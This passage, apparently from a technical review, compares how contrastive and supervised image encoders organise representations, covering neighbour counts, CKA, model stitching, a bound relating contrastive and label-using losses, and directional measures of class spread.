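If classes are locally but not globally dense, a classifier that relies on neighbours might do better than a linear one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a graph convolutional network, which repeatedly mixes each image's numbers with those of the images linked to it. They used the same links as for RLD and gave the network the images' labels but not their representations. They hid between 5% and 50% of the labels during training, and the network learned to predict the hidden ones, in effect by a vote among neighbours with learned weights.

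The graph network was slightly more accurate than the linear classifier for most of the saved ResNet101 and transformer encoders, but the linear classifier was better for ResNet18. Poor global density does not explain this pattern well, because ResNet101's CHI fell the most slowly of the three, so that model should have gained the least from a graph.

Zhang and colleagues also mention in the workshop paper's abstract that the graph network needs fewer parameters. It has 620, against 5,120 for the linear classifier. But to classify an image, it also needs the labelled images and the links between them, and linking every pair among 50,000 images takes 2.5 billion numbers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the memory and computation required are a difficulty.

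The argument that locally dense classes are hard for linear classifiers rests partly on two-dimensional drawings, where the positions of the clumps can easily prevent a straight line from separating the classes. For example, if four clumps sit at the corners of a square and each class has two opposite corners, no straight line separates the classes. But if the clumps move to the corners of a tetrahedron, a plane can separate any two from the other two. With 512 dimensions, a class can consist of many scattered clumps and still be linearly separable.

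Caron and colleagues list nine ResNet-50 encoders trained without labels, some contrastive and some not. On ImageNet, a linear classifier does better than nearest-neighbour classification for all nine, by between 7 and 12 points. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classification had done better with Wu and colleagues' small network.

The number of classes may account for some of this. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds as separate classes, while CIFAR-10 puts all dogs in one class. An ImageNet dog can therefore have neighbours from many other dog classes, but a linear classifier can learn to ignore pose and background and use the few directions that distinguish the breeds. A lack of global density does not generally put linear classifiers at a disadvantage, and where it does, the disadvantage seems to be small.

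### Larger datasets and other label-free methods

Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to repeat their study on ImageNet. Van Gansbeke and colleagues had already used contrastive encoders to count neighbours in 2020, and found that most shared an image's class on CIFAR-10, STL10 (another set with ten classes), ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups. The first half of the finding, that classes are locally dense, therefore extends beyond CIFAR-10.

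Van Gansbeke and colleagues also tested whether each class as a whole forms a compact group. They applied k-means, which divides images into a chosen number of groups by assigning each image to the nearest group centre, and which works best when classes are compact and roughly spherical. With ten groups on CIFAR-10, the best matching of groups to classes was right for 65.9% of held-out images, far below the share of nearest neighbours with the same class in Zhang and colleagues' table. The standard deviation between runs was 5.7 points. They attribute part of the problem to k-means producing groups of very unequal size.

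They then trained a network to assign each image and its 20 nearest neighbours to the same group, while using all ten groups about equally. This raised accuracy to 78.7%, still without labels, and stronger augmentations raised it to 81.8%. In a separate comparison, a network trained only to treat views of one image alike reached 56.3%, while one that also used five neighbours reached 79.3%.

The groups matched the classes so well that chains of neighbours probably run through most of each class, which suggests that a CIFAR-10 class in the contrastive representation is more like a loose, irregular cloud than a set of separate clumps. If the birds formed isolated clumps, no neighbour links would connect them, and the network would have no basis in the neighbour lists for putting them in the same group. The inference is not certain, because the network kept adjusting its representations during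 this step and could have joined separate clumps that shared some features.

K-means on contrastive representations also classified held-out ImageNet images correctly far more often than guessing would. Its accuracy was 65.9% with 50 randomly chosen classes, where guessing would be right about 2% of the time, and fell to 59.7% with 100 classes and 52.5% with 200. Classes in contrastive representations therefore have considerable global structure, though less than in supervised ones, and calling them only locally dense is an exaggeration.

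A different kind of label-free training also groups images by appearance. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) describes a network trained only to remove noise from images, without matching views. Clustering its ImageNet representations with k-means produced one cluster of assorted round objects, one of athletes and dogs on grass, and one of sea creatures against blue. These are the same kind of match as the bird and the airplane, so the contrastive loss cannot be the only cause. A likelier cause is that label-free training does not train a network to ignore the background.

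A comparison using THINGS, a collection of object pictures, provides stronger evidence that contrastive encoders group images by meaning. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that clustering the representations recovered broad human categories nearly as well for contrastive encoders as for supervised ones, and far better than for untrained networks. Masked autoencoders, which learn without labels by filling in missing parts of pictures, did poorly.

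This is surprising given the CIFAR-10 results, because "bird" and "truck" are also fairly broad categories. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues tested supervised encoders on the same labels used to train them. The supervised encoders in the THINGS comparison had presumably learned other labels, so they lacked that advantage, and their lead over contrastive encoders was small.

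## Where in the network the two kinds of training diverge

The neighbour counts on CIFAR-10 describe an encoder's output, but a ResNet-50 computes its output through sixteen successive blocks of layers, and contrastive and supervised training could diverge at any of them. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) compared the two block by block in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* They trained three ResNet-50 networks with SimCLR and three with labels, all on CIFAR-10 and each from a different random start, and recorded each network's representations of the 10,000 test images. None of the networks had trained on these images, so the comparison avoids the likely inflation in Zhang and colleagues' supervised scores.

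### Comparing representations with CKA

The numbers in two networks' representations don't correspond to each other. The fifth number in one network may have nothing to do with the fifth in another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, got around this by comparing relations between images. For each network, they take the dot product of every pair of representations, which gives a table with one row and one column per image. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well two such tables agree:

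$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the first network's representations of images $i$ and $j$, after subtracting the average representation from each, and $L_{ij}$ is the same for the second network. CKA is the cosine similarity of $K$ and $L$, with each table read as one long list. It ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 1 if rotating one network's centered representations and scaling them all by the same factor would produce the other's.

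Suppose two networks each describe four pictures with two numbers, one for the object and one for the background. (The numbers are invented.) In the first network, the object number is 3 for birds and −3 for airplanes, and the background number is 1 for sky and −1 for ground. In the second network, the sizes are reversed, with 1 and −1 for the object and 3 and −3 for the background. These are the dot products of the bird against the sky with all four pictures:

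| | Bird, sky | Bird, ground | Airplane, sky | Airplane, ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 10 | 8 | −8 | −10 |
| Second network | 10 | −8 | 8 | −10 |

The first network places the bird near the other bird, and the second places it near the airplane against the sky. Multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 72, and the squares in each row add up to 328. The other three pictures give the same totals, so CKA is 72/328, or 0.22.

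CKA is low here because it is sensitive to stretching a representation in one direction and shrinking it in another. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity. They proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation can't distinguish representations that have as many independent dimensions as there are images. They also argued that the relative amount of variation in each direction is meaningful, since networks trained from different random starts share the directions in which images vary most.

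### Agreement in the middle, divergence at the end

Each block in a ResNet computes a change and adds it to the representation it received. Grigg and colleagues compared both the changes and the resulting representations in SimCLR and supervised networks. The representations were similar at matching depths through most of the network, then diverged rapidly in the last three of the sixteen blocks. The changes were similar only in the very early layers. Grigg and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training reach similar intermediate representations by different means.

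This agreement is easy to overrate, partly because an accumulated representation carries earlier ones forward. Two networks that start out similar will therefore tend to stay similar for a while, whatever their blocks add. The early similarity also may not require training. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) reports that the early layers of a trained network resemble those of a network with random weights, as measured by both CKA and model stitching.

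CKA can also come out too high when representations have far more dimensions than there are images, a bias that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses. With so many dimensions, unrelated images can all end up nearly at right angles to one another in both networks, which makes the two tables look alike. Grigg and colleagues used whole feature maps, which have very many dimensions. But the changes have exactly as many dimensions as the accumulated representations, and their CKA was much lower, so the bias can't account for the agreement on its own.

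Linear probes became more accurate with depth in both networks, so the divergence in the last blocks did not come from either network losing information about class. Grigg and colleagues then ran two more tests to find out what the late layers were doing.

For the first, they made two randomly augmented copies of the test set and calculated the CKA between each network's representations of the two copies. If the augmentations had no effect on a network's representations, the score would be 1. SimCLR's score rose with depth, most steeply in the last few layers. The supervised network's score started high and fell until the last group of blocks, where it rose slightly.

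The second test compared each layer with the class structure that complete neural collapse would produce. In both networks, the layers came steadily closer to that structure with depth, and in the supervised network this change sped up sharply in the last group of blocks.

SimCLR moved towards the class structure without labels, but supervised training did not produce SimCLR's invariance to augmentation. A likely reason is that cropping or recolouring a picture of a bird doesn't change its class. A network that learns to ignore such changes discards variation that has little to do with class, and on CIFAR-10 most of the images that still look alike share a class. A supervised network only needs its final output to be correct, so its earlier layers can retain information about position and colour.

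Grigg and colleagues found the supervised result surprising, because classification can be seen as learning to ignore every difference between members of a class. A network that completely collapsed each class would ignore any augmentation that preserves class. The small late rise in the supervised score is consistent with a network that has only partially collapsed classes on new images.

However, the study tested each network with the augmentations used in its own training, which for the supervised network were only crops and flips. The supervised network did poorly on this test, which should have been easier, but the study did not measure its response to SimCLR's colour distortions. The study also covers only one architecture and one dataset of small images.

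Grigg and colleagues attribute SimCLR's usefulness to its intermediate features rather than to similarity between the two networks' final representations. That seems mostly right, but probe accuracy kept improving in the last blocks, so those blocks also make class easier to read out.

### Joining two networks together

Bansal and colleagues reached a different conclusion from much the same comparison. They used model stitching, a method that goes back to Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015. It joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a small connector, then trains only the connector on labelled images. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error rate minus that of the network that supplied the upper layers. If the penalty is close to zero, the upper layers can use the other network's representation about as well as their own.

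The connector has to be weak, or it could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues used a 1×1 convolution, which forms weighted sums of the numbers at each position in the feature map but cannot move information between positions. As a check, they joined the lower layers of a random network to a trained one. The penalty was high except when they joined the networks at early layers.

A ResNet-18 with SimCLR layers below and supervised layers above had a stitching penalty of at most 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, while CKA between the two original networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. The penalty was about the same as for stitching two supervised networks with different random starts. Stitching also worked with the supervised layers below. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 encoders trained with SimCLR, DINO and SwAV (a label-free method based on clustering) could each be joined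 to a supervised network at every layer. Bansal and colleagues report penalties of up to 5% across these comparisons.

CKA and stitching can disagree because CKA compares distances, while stitching tests whether the upper layers can use the information. In the four-picture example, a connector that triples the object number and divides the background number by three exactly converts the second network's representation into the first's, so the stitching penalty would be zero even though CKA is 0.22. A linear probe would also separate birds from airplanes perfectly in both networks. But classifying each picture by its nearest neighbour would always succeed in the first network and always fail in the second.

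Bansal and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which adding a thousand random numbers to every representation lowers CKA, but a connector can ignore them. They conclude that SimCLR and supervised representations differ "only superficially", in directions that don't matter for classification. That conclusion is fair if a trained classifier will use the representation, but wrong for retrieving similar pictures, clustering or interpreting an encoder's groups, because these all depend on the distances between representations.

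Contrastive training organises images differently in the sense that the last layers give more weight to some visible properties and less to class, which changes which images are neighbours. This doesn't show that the encoder lacks information about class or that it processes images differently from the first layer onwards. The studies also disagree less than they seem to. Bansal and colleagues joined their ResNets only between blocks, so they tested accumulated representations, which Grigg and colleagues had also found to be similar through most of the network.

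*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) relates the two measures mathematically, using kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, to bound the error after stitching. Similar geometry therefore helps guarantee that stitching will work, but as the example shows, stitching can still work when the geometry differs.

### What successful stitching can hide

A low penalty is weaker evidence of shared information than Bansal and colleagues suggest. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that small ResNets could reach high accuracy when a late layer of one fed a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the connector learns to produce inputs that make the upper layers give the right answers, even if those inputs are unlike the ones the layers normally receive.

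Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that networks can stitch well even when they represent entirely different things. They trained one network to name the colour of blank patches and joined it to the upper layers of a network trained on grey handwritten digits. The combined network sorted the patches by colour with 100% accuracy at every joining point. In another experiment, they replaced the lower network with random vectors clustered around one centre per class. The upper layers of an ImageNet network sorted these vectors with at least 96.6% accuracy at four of six joining points, but under 5% at the two earliest.

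Smith and colleagues think the stitches worked largely because the representations were already well clustered, so the connector only had to match clusters to answers. When they added noise that blurred the clusters, accuracy fell.

Stitching is most informative in the middle layers, where its results agree with CKA. Successful stitching in the early layers means little, because random networks also stitch well there. In the last layers, it mainly shows that classes are easy to separate, which linear probes had already established for SimCLR.

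Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, changed the method so that it also detects differences in what two networks ignore. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the lower network represents it almost exactly like the original. They then train the connector on these synthetic images to reproduce the upper network's response to them, and test it on ordinary images. The connector will work if the upper network also represents the synthetic images like the originals; otherwise, the connector learns the wrong translation.

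Ordinary stitching showed high agreement between the deep layers of a SimCLR network and a supervised one, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With the new method, agreement fell more sharply for SimCLR than for a second supervised network. Athanasiadis and colleagues found the same pattern with other architectures and on a 100-class part of ImageNet. This supports Grigg and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of training ignore different things, and does not rely on CKA. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity for checking the new method.

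### Larger networks

Training still affects geometry in larger networks. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) used CKA to compare 64 vision networks on 23 datasets. In plots for three of the datasets, most networks trained without labels formed distinct groups, as did all those trained on images with text. Networks showed no obvious grouping by architecture or size. The type of training overlapped with the choice of training data, so the data may explain part of the grouping. The comparison also used only late layers, where Grigg and colleagues had found the divergence.

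On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate networks had low representational similarity, as measured by CKA. On datasets restricted to one domain, accurate networks tended to have similar representations. The study suggests that varied scenes provide contextual cues that allow several successful strategies. The ImageNet result limits the broader claim in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) that vision networks become more alike as they grow larger and more capable.

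*The Platonic Defense* (2026) describes a study by Mahaut and Baroni in which layers at similar depths tended to be the most alike across vision networks, but classifiers discarded low-level image statistics more strongly in later layers. We would expect this if supervised training makes networks drop visual detail as they form class structure.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched together much larger networks, mainly DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP2, which also learned from text. Neither is an ordinary supervised classifier, so this does not repeat the SimCLR comparison. Training the connector only on the final task worked badly when the networks were joined at early layers. On a satellite-image task, joining DINOv2 to SigLIP2 after layer 2 of 24 gave 25.1% accuracy, which rose to 51.7% when the connector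 first learned to reproduce SigLIP2's final output.

Early joins remained less accurate than late ones, but much of this weakness comes from the connector or its training, not from a mismatch between networks. When Mai and colleagues inserted the same connector into a single network, accuracy after layer 6 was 41.5% for DINOv2 and 50.5% for SigLIP2, compared with about 69% to 70% after layer 22. This control counts against their suggestion that early layers may hold features specific to each kind of training.

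When joined after layer 22, the mixed networks reached 71.8% and 72.2%, depending on which network supplied the lower layers, slightly better than either network joined to itself. Mai and colleagues take this as a sign that the two networks hold complementary information. If so, large networks with different training differ somewhat in the information they make usable as well as in their distances.

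## A proof that contrastive training comes close to supervised training

Luthra and colleagues make the strongest case that contrastive and supervised training are almost the same, although the studies of CIFAR-10 neighbours and of ResNet layers found that the two kinds of encoder arrange images differently. They proved that the contrastive loss is nearly equal to a loss that uses class labels, and that the difference shrinks as the number of classes grows. They also proved that complete within-class collapse minimizes the label-using loss. On this view, contrastive training is already heading for the supervised arrangement, and placing a bird beside an airplane is a small deviation from it.

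The contrastive loss is provably close to the loss that uses labels, but that loss is supervised in a much weaker sense than cross-entropy. Very different arrangements of the representations can also have nearly equal losses.

### Two losses that differ in one sum

The first loss is the decoupled contrastive loss (DCL), a small variation on InfoNCE that leaves the positive out of the denominator. For an anchor from image $i$, it is

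$$\ell_{\mathrm{DCL}} = -\log\frac{\exp(s_{+})}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(s_j)}$$

where $s_{+}$ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and another view of the same image, and the sum runs over the views of every other image in the dataset. The second is the negatives-only supervised contrastive loss (NSCL), in which the sum skips images that share the anchor's label $y_i$:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{NSCL}} = -\log\frac{\exp(s_{+})}{\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i}\exp(s_j)}$$

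NSCL uses labels only to decide which images to push away. It never pulls two bird images together, unlike Khosla and colleagues' supervised contrastive loss, which counts them as positives. Researchers studying transfer had earlier pretrained networks with a loss nearly the same as NSCL.

The bird against the sky from the first worked example shows the difference. Its positive had an exponential of 6.05, and its negatives had 4.06 (the airplane), 1.49 (the second bird) and 1.00 (the truck). The DCL loss is log(6.55/6.05), or 0.08. NSCL drops the second bird, which gives log(5.06/6.05), or −0.18, so the gap is 0.26. Both losses can be negative because the softmax denominator leaves out the positive.

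To bound the gap in general, let $S$ be the sum of the exponentials for the other images of the anchor's class and $D$ the sum for all other classes. The numerators cancel, so

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DCL}}-\ell_{\mathrm{NSCL}}=\log\frac{D+S}{D}=\log\left(1+\frac{S}{D}\right)$$

This is never negative. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so every exponential lies between 1/e and e. If there are C classes of n images each, S has fewer than n terms per view, each at most e, while D has n(C − 1) terms per view, each at least 1/e. Therefore S/D is at most e²/(C − 1), and

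$$0\le \ell_{\mathrm{DCL}}-\ell_{\mathrm{NSCL}}\le\log\left(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

The upper limit on the gap is about 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.072 for 100 and 0.0074 for 1,000. It allows for the extreme case in which every image of the anchor's class is embedded at the same point as the anchor and every other image at the opposite point. If all similarities were equal, the gap would be only about 0.105, 0.010 and 0.001 for the same numbers of classes.

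The proof holds for any network, images and augmentations. Many earlier theories of contrastive learning needed strong assumptions, such as that two views of an image are statistically independent once their class is known. Luthra and colleagues also checked the result by training ResNet-50 encoders with DCL on four datasets. The gap grew slightly during training but stayed under the limit, and it was smaller with more classes. An encoder trained with DCL also reached an NSCL loss fairly close to that of an encoder trained directly with NSCL.

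### The best arrangement under NSCL

Luthra and colleagues' second theorem covers classes of equal size. It shows that an encoder with the lowest possible NSCL loss must give all views of an image the same representation and arrange the classes as in complete neural collapse, with one point per class and equal spacing between the points.

NSCL collapses the birds to a point even though it never pulls two birds together. It doesn't push birds apart either, and it pushes every bird away from the same non-bird images, so the best position for one bird is also the best for the rest.

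The theorem treats each image's representation as a list of numbers that training can set to anything. This simplification is common in the theory of neural collapse, but it leaves out the network and the content of the images. The theorem also requires representations with at least C − 1 dimensions, where C is the number of classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and so requires 999 dimensions. The loss in SimCLR acts on the output of a projection head, which as standard has only 128, so the theorem does not cover the usual set-up for ImageNet.

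DCL uses no labels, so it cannot lead to full collapse. The argument that contrastive training comes close to supervised training therefore depends on how closely an encoder trained with DCL follows one trained with NSCL.

### Training both encoders from the same start

Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, tested this directly. They trained pairs of encoders from the same random start, with the same batches and the same augmentations, so that only the loss differed. They then compared the arrangements with CKA, which measures how well two networks' tables of similarities between images agree. Galanti and Luthra (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning Supervised Learning*, give these scores after 300 passes through the data:

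| Dataset | Classes | CKA, ResNet-50 | CKA, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

These scores are high, and they are higher for datasets with more classes, as the theory predicts. The networks' weights moved far apart while their representations stayed similar.

The follow-up also tested encoders trained with ordinary cross-entropy and with Khosla and colleagues' supervised contrastive loss. Both were less similar to the contrastive encoder than the NSCL encoder was. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, CKA with the contrastive encoder after 1,000 passes was 0.87 for NSCL and 0.043 for the supervised contrastive loss. Luthra and colleagues plot the cross-entropy scores without giving figures in the text, and describe the agreement as modest, with an early dip and a later rise.

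So contrastive training comes close to NSCL, not to supervised training as people usually practise it. With 100 classes and a batch of 1,024 images, NSCL excludes about ten same-class images from each anchor's negatives and is otherwise identical to DCL. Two encoders that start from the same weights and differ in 1% of their negatives should end up similar.

The accuracies in the follow-up support this reading. Here a classifier assigns each test image to the class with the nearest average representation:

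| Dataset (classes) | Contrastive | NSCL | Supervised contrastive | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 88.4% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 54.6% | 60.1% | 64.1% | 67.4% |
| mini-ImageNet (100) | 60.8% | 63.9% | 74.8% | 75.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200) | 40.6% | 40.8% | 48.6% | 48.3% |

NSCL performs like the other supervised methods with ten classes, but like label-free training with 200, where the two methods that pull images of the same class together score about eight points higher. The gap between DCL and NSCL closes because NSCL uses the labels less as the number of classes grows. This is a more modest result than contrastive training becoming supervised, but it is consistent with the same proof.

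### Random labels and nearly equal losses

The bound depends only on the sizes of the classes. Shuffling ImageNet's labels would turn each "class" into a random mixture of about 1,280 pictures, but the bound for 1,000 equal classes would still be 0.0074. Luthra and colleagues present this as a strength, since DCL approximates NSCL for every such labelling at once.

It is also the main reason why the bound cannot explain grouping by meaning. If closeness to NSCL were enough to make an encoder group images of birds together, it would also be enough to make the encoder group a random mix of birds, trucks and frogs. The grouping of birds must therefore come from something outside the proof, such as the images, the augmentations or the architecture. Wang and Liu's thought experiment about swapping two images leads to the same conclusion.

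The number of classes depends on the labels, not on contrastive training. CIFAR-100 has 100 fine labels and 20 coarse ones. For the same encoder, the limit is 0.072 with the fine labels and 0.33 with the coarse ones.

*Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (Lee, 2025) gives a separate derivation that does take the images into account. It starts from a supervised objective that pulls each image towards the average of its class and pushes it away from the nearest other class average. Without labels, the class average is unknown, so Lee replaces it with the average of the image's own views. After further approximation, this gives a loss of the same form as DCL.

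This substitute is better the closer an image's average view lies to its class average. In ImageNet experiments that added augmentations to SimCLR or removed them, encoders with a smaller distance between the two averages tended to be more accurate. Part of that correlation is expected, since images near their class average are easier to classify. But it is at least plausible that the derivation depends on this distance, because cropping and recolouring a bird can produce something like another bird, whereas no augmentation turns it into a typical member of a random class.

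The other difficulty is that nearly equal losses don't imply similar representations, which Luthra and colleagues list among the limitations of their first paper. A simple calculation shows how serious this is. Take 1,000 equal classes and compare two arrangements, both of which give all views of an image the same representation. In the first, every class has collapsed to a point, and the points are equally spaced. In the second, every image is at right angles to every other image, so the arrangement has no class structure whatever. (This needs as many dimensions as there are images, but the theorem places no upper limit on dimensions.)

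The first arrangement has the lowest possible NSCL loss. The second has an NSCL loss that is higher by 1/999, or about 0.001, but its DCL loss is lower by about 0.0007. Total collapse and no grouping at all therefore differ by much less than 0.0074 under either loss, so knowing that DCL and NSCL differ by less than 0.0074 isn't enough to tell which arrangement an encoder will resemble.

In the follow-up, the agreement between real DCL and NSCL encoders also declined when training went on much longer than 1,000 passes. The first paper trained a network twice as wide for 2,000 passes and measured accuracy with 100 labelled images per class. On mini-ImageNet, classification by nearest class average reached 69.0% for DCL and 79.8% for NSCL, although the gap between the losses there is at most 0.072. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 57.3% and 70.8%. The networks and tests differ from those in the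 follow-up, so the comparison is rough, but NSCL's small advantage seems to accumulate slowly.

### What happens at ordinary temperatures

The first paper writes both losses without a temperature, which is the same as setting it to 1. Contrastive training generally uses a lower value, such as Wu and colleagues' 0.07 or the 0.3 that worked best for Wang and Liu. Dividing every similarity by a temperature τ turns the e² in the bound into e^(2/τ), which grows very quickly as τ falls:

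| Classes | Limit at τ = 1 | Limit at τ = 0.5 | Limit at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.96 | 17.8 |
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.44 | 15.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0074 | 0.053 | 13.1 |

An encoder that gave every image the same representation would have a DCL loss of about 7 on a batch of 1,024 images, so a limit of 13 is of no practical use. With a temperature of 0.5 and 1,000 classes, however, the limit is still small.

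The true gap between DCL and NSCL may be far below the limit, but there is reason to expect it to widen at low temperatures. It equals −log(1 − a), where a is the share of the denominator that comes from the anchor's own class. A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the nearest images, so the two losses differ most when those images belong to the anchor's class. In Zhang and colleagues' contrastive ResNet18, about 88% of the ten nearest neighbours shared the image's class. If those ten carried all the weight, the gap would be about 2.1.

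The follow-up does include the temperature, both in its losses and as e^(2/τ) in its bounds. In its experiments at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, the two encoders agreed most at 1.0 on all four datasets, as the theory predicted. However, 1.0 is higher than the temperatures that usually work best.

The follow-up's guarantees about representations are weaker than its experimental results. The proof tracks a simplified process that adjusts the similarities between images directly, with a separate argument that ordinary training stays near it. One step bounds the total difference between the softmax weights under the two losses, which can never exceed 2. Luthra and colleagues give a bound of about 0.01 for 1,000 classes and batches of 512, but this omits the allowance for batches that happen to contain many images of one class. With the allowance, their formula gives about 1.7 at a temperature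 of 1, even for a single training step, and about 13 at a temperature of 0.5.

The allowance is so large because the proof uses a general inequality about random samples. A batch of 512 contains, on average, about half an image from any one of 1,000 classes, but the inequality only limits the number to about 53. The guarantee also weakens exponentially during training, and Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that it can become vacuous after the first few passes in large-scale training. The evidence that the two encoders stay close therefore comes from the measured CKA scores, and the bounds are mainly useful for predicting which settings will help.

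### Wide classes that are narrow in one direction

The more lasting contribution of this work is a way of measuring classes that explains how an encoder can spread them widely and still make them easy to separate. The usual measure is class-distance-normalised variance. For classes i and j, it is

$$V_{ij}=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the class averages and $\sigma_i^2$ is the average squared distance of class i's images from their own average. A small value means that the class is compact compared with its distance from the other class. Complete collapse gives zero.

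The directional version counts only the spread along the straight line between the two averages:

$$\tilde V_{ij}=\frac{\sigma_{ij}^2}{\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2}$$

Here $\sigma_{ij}^2$ is the variance of class i's images along that line. This version leaves out spread at right angles to the line, because such spread does not make an image of one class look more like the other.

The four invented pictures from the earlier CKA example show the distinction. The first network gave each picture an object number of 3 or −3 and a background number of 1 or −1, while the second gave each an object number of 1 or −1 and a background number of 3 or −3.

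| Network | Classes | Variance within a class | Squared distance between averages | Ordinary measure | Directional measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bird, airplane | 1 | 36 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Second | Bird, airplane | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Second | Sky, ground | 1 | 36 | 0.03 | 0 |

In the second network, the spread among the birds is larger than the distance between the birds and the airplanes. But a linear probe can still separate the two classes, because all the spread runs along the background direction.

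Contrastive encoders behave somewhat like the second network. In Luthra and colleagues' first paper, DCL training reduced the directional measure about tenfold but the ordinary measure only modestly, while NSCL training reduced both substantially. This is consistent with the nearly constant CH score that Zhang and colleagues found, since that score, like the ordinary measure, includes spread in every direction.

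*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) extended the measurements to SimCLR, VICReg (which uses no negatives and instead keeps the numbers in the representation varied and uncorrelated), a masked autoencoder and DINOv2, each trained for 1,000 passes over mini-ImageNet. The directional measure fell from roughly 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.125. The ordinary measure again fell only modestly, and in some cases it rose for a while.

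A directional value of 0.03 means the standard deviation along the line is about 18% of the distance between the averages. At 0.125, it is about 35%. If the images followed a bell curve along the line, between 0.2% and 8% of them would lie past the midpoint, compared with 24% to 36% at the start of training.

Masked autoencoders and DINOv2 show the same pattern, though neither pushes apart the images in a batch as DCL does. The near-equality of DCL and NSCL therefore cannot explain why the classes in these two methods narrow, and it isn't needed to explain the narrowing in SimCLR. The directional measure also distinguishes real classes from random ones, whereas the bound on the losses does not. Random classes have almost the same average, so the measure, which divides by the squared distance between the averages, would be very large for them.

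### Classifying with a few labelled images

Luthra and colleagues used the directional measure to limit the errors of a simple classifier. The classifier takes m labelled images of each class, averages their representations, and assigns a new image to the nearest average. Suppose first that it has the exact class averages, a distance d apart. It mistakes an image of class i for class j only if the image lies at least d/2 from its own average in the direction of the other. By Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a quantity strays far from its average, the probability of this is at most

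$$\frac{\sigma_{ij}^2}{(d/2)^2}=4\tilde V_{ij}$$

Spread in other directions has no effect here. It matters when the classifier has only a few labelled images, because the estimated averages then differ from the true averages, and the error is larger when the class is widely spread. The full bound therefore adds terms that depend on the ordinary measure and shrink as m grows.

The bound in the first paper was much looser. For C′ classes and at least ten labelled images of each, it was

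$$\text{error}\le(C'-1)\left[14\,\tilde V+\frac{28.5}{m}\,V\right]$$

with both measures averaged over pairs of classes. The proof of the second term, in the version of June 2025, contains a slip. It divides by m² where the variance of an average of m images only justifies dividing by m. The 2026 paper restates the earlier bound with terms that shrink more slowly, as 1/√m, and finds that it stays above 50% in tests with two classes, where guessing would do as well.

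The 2026 bound has the factor 4 derived above, and Luthra and colleagues show that no smaller factor can hold for every distribution. With the measured directional values, the bound for two classes and many labelled images is between 12.5% and 50%. This is well above the bell-curve estimates because the bound must also hold for much less convenient distributions. In tests on encoders that other groups had trained, including two that learned from images with text, the bound followed the actual errors closely and fell below 50% with a moderate number of labelled images.

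Those tests used pairs of mini-ImageNet classes. The bound adds up the possible confusions between every pair, so for 100 classes even a directional value of 0.03 would give an error limit above 100%. The bound explains why two classes are easy to tell apart from a few examples, but it doesn't predict how accurate an encoder will be on all of ImageNet. Most of the image-only encoders in the tests had trained on ImageNet, which contains the mini-ImageNet classes, so the results don't show how the measure behaves on kinds of images that are new to the encoder.

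The directional measure explains the accuracy of linear classifiers better than that of nearest-neighbour classifiers, because two encoders with the same directional value can have very different neighbours, as the two invented networks do. This fits Caron and colleagues' ImageNet results, where linear classifiers were more accurate than nearest-neighbour classifiers.

### Serving several labellings at once

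An encoder that mapped every bird to the same point would lose the difference between sky and ground. A contrastive encoder can keep that difference and still separate birds from other classes, provided that the two distinctions lie in different directions. Luthra and colleagues proved a form of this in 2026. If two labellings are independent, have classes of equal size and have small directional values, then the lines that separate the classes of one labelling must be nearly at right angles to those of the other.

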